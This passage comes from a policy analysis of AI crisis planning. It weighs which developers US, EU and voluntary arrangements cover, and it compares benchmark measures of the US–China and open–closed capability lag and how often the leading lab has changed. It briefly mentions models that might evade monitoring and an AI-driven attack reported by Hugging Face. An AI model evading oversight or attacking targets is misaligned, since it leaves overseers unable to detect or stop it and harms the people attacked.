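where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces, called tokens, in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying DeepSeek's January 2025 reasoning model, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-thirtieth of California's threshold. Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in 2023, comes out at about 3.8 × 10²⁴ by the same method.

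Newer models may well be above the compute threshold, and California also counts compute used for later training. But a follower that saves compute by learning from stronger models can reach a given level of capability while remaining exempt, so the companies that catch up with the least compute are among the most likely to be exempt. A small European developer will often be exempt too, either because it uses too little compute or, for the heavier duties, because its revenue is below the threshold.

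The EU AI Act reaches further abroad because it applies to providers that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are established. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, unless its model qualifies for an open-source exemption. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold on other grounds. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

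On paper, the Act therefore covers a Chinese or Gulf developer that sells its models in Europe on the same terms as a small European developer. Developers of models below the systemic-risk threshold still have some duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. But a developer that sells nothing in Europe can stay outside the Act. A model that a company uses only for its own research may also fall outside it, which is a serious gap if the crisis comes from an internal system.

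The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and ask its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with large European sales would take these powers seriously. But using them could take too long in a crisis, and withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop it from running in Shenzhen or Abu Dhabi.

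In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within days of asking, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The order did not affect DeepSeek's training or its service elsewhere, and anyone could still download the weights. In an AI emergency, an equally fast order would help protect Italian users but wouldn't contain the model.

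### Voluntary agreements

Evaluators can learn much more from a developer that cooperates. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests models that companies choose to provide. These arrangements help with detection and attribution, but the institutes can't order a developer to stop, and a developer without an agreement doesn't have to give them access.

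The institutes can also examine foreign models whose weights are public. In September 2025, the American centre published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models, which it could download and test without an agreement with the company. This kind of testing shows what a released model can do, but it gives no access to newer private models or to the records investigators would need after an incident.

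Companies also share warnings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 the members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one member found that a certain method made its models evade monitoring, the others could look for the same problem. All six are American, so a similar discovery in China, the Gulf or Europe might not reach them.

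Voluntary agreements can include a wider group of developers. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies committed to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below agreed limits. The companies included Zhipu AI from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral from France. No authority can enforce these promises, but they give each company a public standard to answer to, and probably give foreign officials someone to contact there.

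The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has a narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. All the signatories are American, and some large American companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and the government can't enforce it in court. The auditors could still detect problems early, especially if they get the kind of access Amodei wanted for outside evaluators.

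The table shows which developers each arrangement covers, and whether anyone could enforce it in the first few days of a crisis.

| Arrangement | Chinese developer | Gulf developer | Small European developer | Enforceable in days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Only above the size thresholds | Only above the size thresholds | Probably too small for most duties | No; they require reports, and penalties take longer |
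| EU AI Act | If it puts a model on the EU market | If it puts a model on the EU market | Yes, with lighter duties for most models | Perhaps for access to the EU market; not for systems abroad |
| US and UK testing | Only by consent, or after it releases the weights | Only by consent, or after it releases the weights | Only by consent, or after it releases the weights | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not among the six members listed above | Not among the six members listed above | Not among the six members listed above | No |
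| Seoul commitments | Zhipu AI signed | G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute signed | Mistral signed | No |
| White House Accord | Did not sign | Did not sign | Did not sign | No |
| Defense Production Act | No, unless it relies on American suppliers | Only through American suppliers | Only through American suppliers | Possibly, though its use for this is contested |
| Proposed UK power over data centres | Only for systems in Britain | Only for systems in Britain | Only for systems in Britain | Yes, if Parliament passes it |

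The arrangements that cover the most developers are mostly the hardest to enforce quickly. The strongest powers apply to companies, suppliers or buildings in one country. American powers partly reach a Gulf developer because it may depend on American chips and cloud companies. The US government could threaten to withhold future shipments, but chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep running unless an American company operated them or the local government helped shut them down.

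### The case for partial coverage

The arrangements can still be useful despite these gaps. If the most capable AI is likely to come from an American company, a plan that works only for American companies is likely to be available when needed. It's also much easier to prepare than one that requires every government to agree. Waiting for full coverage would leave even the most likely cases without a response.

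A simple calculation supports this. Let p be the chance that a crisis begins at a developer the arrangements cover, and let q be the chance that each of the four steps works there. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of a full response is

p × q⁴.

Suppose coverage (p) is 70 percent and the reliability of each step (q) is 80 percent. The response then works in about 29 percent of crises. Raising coverage to 90 percent increases this to 37 percent, while raising the reliability of each step to 90 percent instead increases it to 46 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why practising with companies already inside the arrangements may be worth more than recruiting new ones.

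Covered developers account for a smaller share of the danger if uncovered developers are less careful. Seven of the ten most capable developers might be covered but account for only half of the danger. Extra agreements with the same companies don't reach the others. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to both the Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord, so the two together cover only slightly more developers than either does alone.

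Governments can fill part of the gap by requiring reports from the targets of AI attacks as well as from developers. The first public warning of the July attack came from its target, Hugging Face. A hospital, bank or power company can report an attack wherever the AI came from, often before anyone knows who built it. Such reports come later than a warning from inside the developer and don't give anyone the power to stop the system. But they would let officials start protecting other targets while they look for its source.

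## How a lead is measured, and why the measurements disagree

A company that plans to use its lead for safety work has to know how long the lead is, but published estimates differ widely. In the last three months of 2026, reports put the best Chinese models 3 percent, three months, six to seven months, and as much as nine months behind the best American ones. These figures come from different tests and often concern different models. The six-to-seven-month figure covers only hacking ability, and the nine-month figure is a projection.

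Many estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States. In 2026 the two comparisons were nearly the same, because the strongest open-weight models were mostly Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. If Chinese companies started keeping their best models closed, the open-weight figures would make China look further behind than it was.

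### Score gaps and time lags

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and an index combines several benchmarks into one number. The simplest way to measure a lead is to subtract the follower's score from the leader's. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

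To turn points into months, a planner has to know how fast the frontier is rising. If the gap is G points and the frontier rises by g points a year, then

lag in months ≈ 12 × G / g.

Epoch estimates the recent rise at about 15 points a year. At that rate, 8 points equal 6.4 months, and the interval of 7 to 11 points equals 5.6 to 8.8 months.

A time lag, measured as the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score, avoids this assumption. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch gives it 151.6 points. That is above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, which has 150.0, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025, which has 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind when it came out.

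The score gap implied nearly the same lead that day. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was 6.1 points ahead, which converts to 4.9 months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points, or 6.2 months, while the time lag had grown by only three days. A score gap jumps whenever the leader releases something better, whereas a time lag grows by one day each day and falls only when the follower releases something better. The two measures can therefore give opposite impressions of the race in the same week.

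For each day in the period, Epoch finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It then averages the lags. To allow for uncertainty, it resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. By this rule, the average lag was four months. If the open-weight model had to have the higher score, the lag would be six months, close to the 6.4 months that the score gap implies.

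The two extra months depend entirely on how generously the follower is judged. A leader that wants to pause should use the shorter figure, because the danger is that a rival is already closer than the scores suggest.

### Keeping the scale fixed

Comparisons over several years are harder because tests become too easy. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes the benchmarks used to judge the best models in the days of Meta's Llama 2 as simple multiple-choice questions, word problems and short programming exercises. Modern models do so well on these that the scores no longer separate them. Testers then bring in harder tests, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones.

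Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has revised its widely quoted Intelligence Index several times. Version 5.0 has nine tests, as did version 4.1.1, but five are new and the other four are newer versions of earlier tests. The blogger datamager replayed old versions of the index from archived leaderboards and found that one revision changed the published scores of the same models by about 30 percent on average.

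Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, keeps scores from different versions apart because a difference between versions may come from the tests as well as from the models (Raschka, 2026). He compares releases since May 2024 on a separate scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* uses the same scale to compare the United States with China.

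The Progress Index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the test together. In a common form, the chance that a model of ability θ passes a task of difficulty b is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. A model one unit better passes 73 percent of the time, and a model four units better passes 98 percent. Beyond that point, more ability hardly changes the score, so an easy test can make two very different models look alike. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as enough other models took both tests. If few did, the comparison is weak.

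Raschka counts the days between the release of the earliest publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score and the day a model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind. These figures show no steady trend, and Amazon, an American company, had the longest lag.

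Scores on Epoch's index can also change. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months, and it described a gap of about 7 points as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In its May 2026 table, those two models are less than 3 points apart, presumably because Epoch had re-estimated the scores with new results. The increase in Epoch's lag estimate from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models were falling further behind, especially since the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second covers five months.

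### The figures from autumn 2026

The lowest figure came from Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence. On 5 October he put the best Chinese models 3 percent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

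Some of that narrowing was probably real. In July, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, had judged in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. But the 3 percent figure understates the remaining difference. DeepSeek's model lost 14 percent more points than Anthropic's. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, so the result is stronger evidence about one very good model than about Chinese developers in general.

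Artificial Analysis' figures seem to show the opposite trend. The August scores below come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the September scores from Artificial Analysis' *All Releases*, the November scores from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and the December scores from HeadTopics.

| Date in 2026 | Index | Anthropic model | Moonshot model | Gap |
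|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Intelligence Index | Claude Opus 5: 63 | Kimi K3: 60 | 3 points |
| September | Intelligence Index, after a revision | Claude Fable 5.1: 53 | Kimi K3: 44 | 9 points |
| Late November | Intelligence Index, after another revision | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 points |
| 3 December | Progress Index v1 | Claude Fable 5.2: 368 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 337 | 31 points, or 93 days |

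Kimi K3's score fell 16 points between August and September because Artificial Analysis changed the tests, not because the model got worse. Anthropic had also released a better model, so the increase from 3 points to 9 reflects both the new tests and real progress, and these scores alone don't show how much each contributed. The same applies to the increase from 9 to 18.

On the Progress Index, the lag was 95 days when Kimi K3's weights came out, 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's did, and 93 days on 3 December. The 29-day increase is the time that had passed since Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.2 widened the gap in points but did not affect the lag, because Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached 337 on 1 September. In months, the open-weight models were about as far behind in early December as in the summer.

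Percentages are even less comparable, since they depend on where a scale starts. Around the beginning of December, tests by one company put Kimi K3.1 Pro 28 percent behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index and 8 percent behind on the Progress Index.

The six-to-seven-month figure concerns GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Tom's Hardware described it as a gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The finding of 16 October in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is narrower. It says that GLM-5.3 was at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on an index of cyber skills. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, the index is built from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can write code that exploits a security flaw. A planner worried about hacking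 should take the figure seriously, but it is not an estimate of the general lead.

The nine-month figure began with a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. Its data ran to 1 September. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data collected by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task a model can complete. In November, Tom's Hardware gave Mozilla's range as three to six months and added, without explaining how it arrived at the number, that the gap could grow to nine months if measures against distillation held Chinese developers back further.

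That may turn out to be correct, but it was not the case in November. A developer nine months behind at the end of November would have had a model about as good as the best American one from late February. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with an American model from September.

### What the scores leave out

All these comparisons leave out models that only their developers' staff can use. Suppose the leader keeps a new model to itself for h months before release, and the follower does so for k months. The real lag is then

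public lag + h − k.

If the public lag is four months, but the leader waits three months to release its finished model and the follower waits one, the real lag is six months. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the real lag is shorter than the public one. Epoch AI expects its own figure to be too low because leading closed developers don't always release their best models. This became more important late in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back for safety reasons. Followers also delay releases, as Z.ai did with the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the hacking risk. Methods that date a model by the release of its weights, such as Raschka's, count such a delay as extra development time.

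Developers also train for the tests. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* that many companies buy data for the benchmarks where they trail, and that GLM-5.3 was probably a narrower model than its American rivals. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Applying the same correction to Epoch's four-month lag would make it nearly eight months. That is probably too high, because private testers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies, which may lower the models' scores by running them badly.

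The choice of tests and testers can matter as much as the model. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2, its model of June 2026, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have made it no more than about two months behind. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used the Intelligence Index and found GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.4, 3.4 months behind. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and judged the model similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai based its claim on coding benchmarks, where Chinese models are strongest, so the three results don't necessarily contradict one another.

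Moonshot's own results for Kimi K3 have the same problem. The model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But it scored below Sol on the Intelligence Index.

An average can also hide opposite trends. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a company blog post, found that open models' lag in coding had shrunk from 15 months to a month or two. The average lag across all the datasets it examined had stayed just under five months, and the gap had grown moderately in most areas other than coding. The forecast in its title, that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, came from one way of extending the trend. The best open model was 93 days behind on that date by Raschka's method.

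The size of a lead also depends on whether the comparison accounts for cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) points out that much of the progress on benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run, so scores alone may give a distorted view of what a user gets for a dollar. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting led Kimi K3 by 9 points, but it cost $7.63 per task, compared with $2.00 for Kimi K3. At its lowest setting it cost $2.37 and scored 47, only 3 points more than Kimi K3, so two-thirds of the lead came from spending more on each task.

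That part of the lead is still real for a developer with plenty of chips. Models often do better when they can work on a problem for longer. In a test of hacking skills described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. If two countries had equally good models, the one with several times the compute could therefore get much better results, and Parrack claims the United States has that advantage.

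Small differences in reliability can matter more than an index suggests. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish a 20-step job without an error 36 percent of the time. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it will do so 82 percent of the time. METR usually measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, but a 50 percent success rate is far too low for running a power grid or doing safety research without close supervision. Lambert recommends in Interconnects that developers report each test separately, because an average can hide one very weak result.

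### Which measure to use for which decision

A leader deciding how long to slow down needs to know how far its best internal model is ahead of its rival's, measured in time. Outsiders can only estimate this lead, so a crisis plan should use a low figure. The plan also needs an estimate of how fast the rival will progress. A three-month lead means only that the leader took three months to get from the rival's current level to its own, and the rival could take more or less time.

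Planners can combine that estimate with the score gap. If a rival is 8 ECI points behind, it needs 6.4 months to reach the leader's present level at 15 points a year, or about two months at 45 points a year. During a crunch period, planners would do better to track the gap in points and keep updating their estimate of the rival's speed than to rely on the previous year's lag in months.

Officials preparing for a particular danger, such as AI that can help make a biological weapon, should ignore the general indexes and measure the lag on that ability. If they want to know when anyone will be able to download a model that has it, they should measure to the date the weights are released. If they are worried about what a foreign developer can do in private, the date it finished training matters more, and they may need intelligence agencies to find that date.

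To judge how much a rival could do with its AI, planners need to know what each task costs and how many chips the rival has. A government facing a hundred thousand copies of a slightly weaker system could be in more trouble than one facing a thousand copies of the best system. Longer-term questions, such as whether export controls are increasing the American lead, require a fixed scale, which should cover several releases from each side. The autumn figures from the Intelligence Index would have suggested a dramatic American success, but the apparent gain came largely from a change in the tests.

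None of these measures is precise enough to support a plan that assumes one particular American company is in the lead. Within four weeks in February and March 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI released GPT-5.4. Epoch's scores for them are 155.3, 156.6 and 156.1. The 1.3-point spread equals about a month of progress, which is less than the uncertainty in any of the three scores. Any of the companies could also have had a better model that it hadn't released.

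## How often the leader has changed, and how well it was foreseen

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release on 14 March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024, and Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. Those models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

For most crisis plans, a new leading model matters less than a new leading company, because a company that replaces its own best model keeps the same managers and safety framework.

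### Nine changes of company

The periods below are based on Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. In its July count, Epoch AI dated Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier.

| Company in front | From | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
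| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 31 March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84 by 1 September | Claude Fable 5 |

Nine of the 17 changes of leading model put a different company in the lead. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI either lost or regained the lead in all nine, so Google and Anthropic never took it from each other. OpenAI led for 668 of the 831 days between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, or about four-fifths of the time.

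The leading company on this index changed about every three and a half months on average. That is slower than the monthly reshuffling of leaderboard positions that *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes. The changes have probably continued at a similar rate. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes of leading company since GPT-4, up to a later date when the record was 174 points.

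Some of the changes are too small to trust. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the 90 percent confidence interval for Opus's score is almost 7 points wide. The lead in the summer of 2026 is even less certain. ProPakistani reported in June that Claude Fable 5 was one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In July, after Epoch re-estimated the scores, GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead. In September Claude Fable 5 was ahead again by 0.8 points, although neither model had changed.

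Epoch AI treats models within one point of each other as equal when it compares the United States with China. If a company must likewise beat the previous record by more than one point to take the lead, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5 no longer count as new leaders, and the lead changes companies six times instead of nine.

### The leader a year later

A planner might make an agreement with the leading company and expect to need it in a year. In 10 of the 20 months from March 2024 to October 2025, the company that led on the first day of the month also led 12 months later.

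Two of the results are doubtful. The September scores end before 1 October 2026, so the count relies on the assumption that OpenAI was leading again by then because it had released GPT-6 Astra. If it wasn't, the total falls to 9. If Epoch's July scores decide who led on 1 July 2026, the total rises to 11. The one-point rule raises it to 14.

The average combines very different results for different companies. OpenAI led at the start on 14 dates and also led a year later on 10 of them. Anthropic or Google led at the start on the other six, and in each case the starting leader was no longer ahead a year later. A planner who changed partner each time a new company took the lead would have done worse than one who chose the company that had led for most of the previous year. That company was OpenAI on all 20 dates, and it led a year later on 15 of them.

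| Time after the starting date | The starting leader was in front | OpenAI was in front |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| 6 months | 13 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| 12 months | 10 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The other companies held the lead so briefly that even a three-month plan would often have named the wrong leader.

This is a small sample because the dates overlap. The failures for July, August and September 2024 all come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's single lead. The scores are also retrospective, so a planner in 2024 could not have used them, although GPT-4's long lead was obvious at the time. Choosing the long-standing leader also fails when the ranking changes permanently. Arbel and Tokson note that Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. A planner who had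 stayed with the established leader would have been planning around the wrong company when GPT-4 came out.

How confident a planner is matters as well as which company the planner names. A common way of scoring forecasts, the Brier score, averages the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

B = (1/n) × Σ(p − o)².

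Lower scores are better. A planner who was 90 percent sure each time that the current leader would still lead in a year would have scored 0.41, and one who put the chance at 50 percent would have scored 0.25. OpenAI led on 15 of the 20 later dates, so a planner who forecast each time that it would lead would have scored 0.21 with 90 percent confidence and 0.19 with 75 percent. A plan that treats its chosen company as certain to lead assumes even more confidence than the 90 percent forecasts.

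### Leads that public scores miss

The index dates models by their release, so it can show the wrong leader. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. For the last 16 days before that release, Google held the record with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 2.4 points lower than o3. OpenAI could well have been ahead the whole time, though it may have improved o3 between the announcement and the release.

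Anthropic may have taken the lead earlier than the scores suggest. The July data list an early preview of Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, without a score. If that preview was better than GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic was already ahead before it released Claude Fable 5 in June. In that case, anyone planning around the best public model would have been working with the wrong company during some of the months when a warning was most useful.

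Which developer counts as the leader also depends on the index used. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's best model second on its Intelligence Index, even after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Eighteen American record-setters

American companies made GPT-4 and all 17 models that led after it. A planner who assumed that the leading developer would be American would have been right on all 20 dates, under either set of scores. The assumption about the leading country has much better support than the assumption about the leading company.

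The label "American" needs a small qualification because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Epoch's comparison of the two countries, which used data to December 2025, lists the company's models as both American and British. If one of these models caused a crisis, British authorities might be able to reach some of the responsible staff sooner than American authorities could.

In that comparison, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 onwards. The gap was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. The smallest gap was four months. Epoch noted that no Chinese model had yet passed o3, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 did so on its release in January 2026.

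The distance between the countries has also varied a good deal since then, as the September scores show.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1: 139.7 | o1: 142.7 | 3.0 |
| 11 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2: 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro: 155.1 | 8.6 |
| 23 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6: 151.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro: 161.7 | 10.7 |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3: 157.3 | Claude Fable 5: 162.5 | 5.2 |

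Extending the trend from the first date would have suggested that China would soon catch up. By April 2026 the gap had more than tripled, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that the United States was pulling away, but Kimi K3 halved the gap less than three months later.

The assumption that a small group of Western developers will be in front has a weaker record than the assumption about the leading country. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held first place, but DeepSeek was second for five weeks. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, scored 140, well above the best models from Google (about 135) and Anthropic (about 134). Anthropic passed DeepSeek on 24 February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

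In the September 2026 scores, Kimi K3 put Moonshot third among all companies, just ahead of Google and further ahead of xAI and Meta. Google was only 0.2 points behind, so their order is uncertain. Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have called for a slowdown. An agreement among those four companies would have included the two strongest, but it would have left out Moonshot, a competitor about as strong as the agreement's third-strongest member, Google.

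### Misjudged rivals before AI

American planners both overestimated and underestimated their rivals during the nuclear age. Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb feared that Germany was ahead. Germany gave up trying to build one quickly in 1942, but Allied investigators did not learn this until late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the American project, but almost everyone else stayed.

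In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably have a bomb by the middle of 1953, but they tested one the next month, on 29 August. In 1960, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence, helped by satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers.

Secrecy made all three mistakes possible. Planners can check forecasts about AI much sooner, because developers release most of their important models within months.

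### What planners expected, and what DeepSeek changed

Karnofsky's 2022 plan assumed that its fictional leader, Magma, had six months to two years before anyone else was likely to deploy a comparable system. GPT-4's lead was within that range, as another company took 352 days to release a higher-scoring model. Later leads were shorter. Other companies passed o1 after 104 days, GPT-5 after 103 and GPT-5.5 Pro after 47. Of the later models, only o3 reached Karnofsky's six-month minimum, at 216 days, though xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 84 days.

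Aschenbrenner was right in 2024 that Western labs would lead, but their lead did not reach the two years he used as an example. The longest American lead in Epoch's comparison was 14 months, and it had ended by the time he wrote.

DeepSeek-R1 was a surprise. From DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024 to DeepSeek-V3 that December, the company's best score rose by about 13 points a year. At that rate, its best model on 20 January 2025 would have scored about 134. DeepSeek-R1 scored almost 6 points more, which is about five months of progress at the frontier's recent speed.

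DeepSeek-R1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had released the first such models only four months earlier. Arbel and Tokson think OpenAI's release showed competitors that the approach worked and was worth copying, even though OpenAI said little about its methods. Forecasters therefore misjudged how soon DeepSeek could adopt a new method more than they misjudged its general rate of progress.

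Soon afterwards, Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, that people were overreacting. For more than a year, Anthropic had regarded DeepSeek as probably the most capable Chinese developer. He thought the model's low cost fitted an existing trend, in which the cost of a given level of capability fell about fourfold each year. He did see it as new that a Chinese company had joined the three to five American companies that could build models at or near the frontier.

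He expected DeepSeek's later position to depend on chips. He repeated an outside estimate that the company had about 50,000, and thought export controls could stop Chinese companies from getting a million. If the controls worked, he thought the United States could use part of its lead for safety. With a two-year lead, for example, American companies might spend six months making their systems safe.

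Eighteen months later, this forecast looks partly right. No Chinese company had taken the lead, which is what he would have expected if the controls worked. But in the September scores, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all had models at roughly the level of the best from Google, xAI and Meta. He had said that other Chinese companies might follow DeepSeek, but not how likely he thought that was. The two-year lead in his example also never appeared, and the six months of it he wanted to use would have taken up nearly all of the average American lead.

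Amodei was more accurate about when the argument for slowing down would get stronger. He told ChinaTalk that there wasn't yet enough evidence of danger to persuade two rival superpowers to pause, but that developers would learn a lot in the next 12 to 18 months. He published his proposal for pacing the frontier in September 2026, just after that period ended.

### Near misses and false claims of parity

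In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, the leading Chinese developer is about six months behind in mid-2026. By the September scores, the best Chinese model on 30 June 2026 was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. The United States had first passed its level on 11 December 2025, so the lag was a little over six and a half months, which makes the forecast very good for one made more than a year in advance. Kimi K3 reduced the lag to about four and a half months in July.

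The story was less accurate about companies. Its leader, OpenBrain, stays in front throughout, and its competitors start three to nine months behind. This also seemed about right in late May 2026, when Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4.8, which was at a level OpenAI had passed 12 weeks earlier. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and either took the lead or drew level, depending on the edition of the scores. A plan that relied on OpenAI's lead would then have been out of date.

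Other observers announced Chinese parity too early. In spring 2026, *Epoch AI Index Shows GPT-5.4 Pro Leads*, a short brief on the website of the technology company Tech Jack Solutions, claimed that the gap between the United States and China had effectively closed, and placed an Alibaba model within three points of the best American ones. That model does not appear in the September scores. In those scores, Alibaba's best model from before mid-April was 9 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, and the gap between the countries was close to its largest since DeepSeek-R1. The brief also says that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found Chinese and American models trading places at the top of performance rankings. They may have done so in other rankings, but never in Epoch's. Doubleword's forecast that an open model would reach the frontier by early December was also too early.

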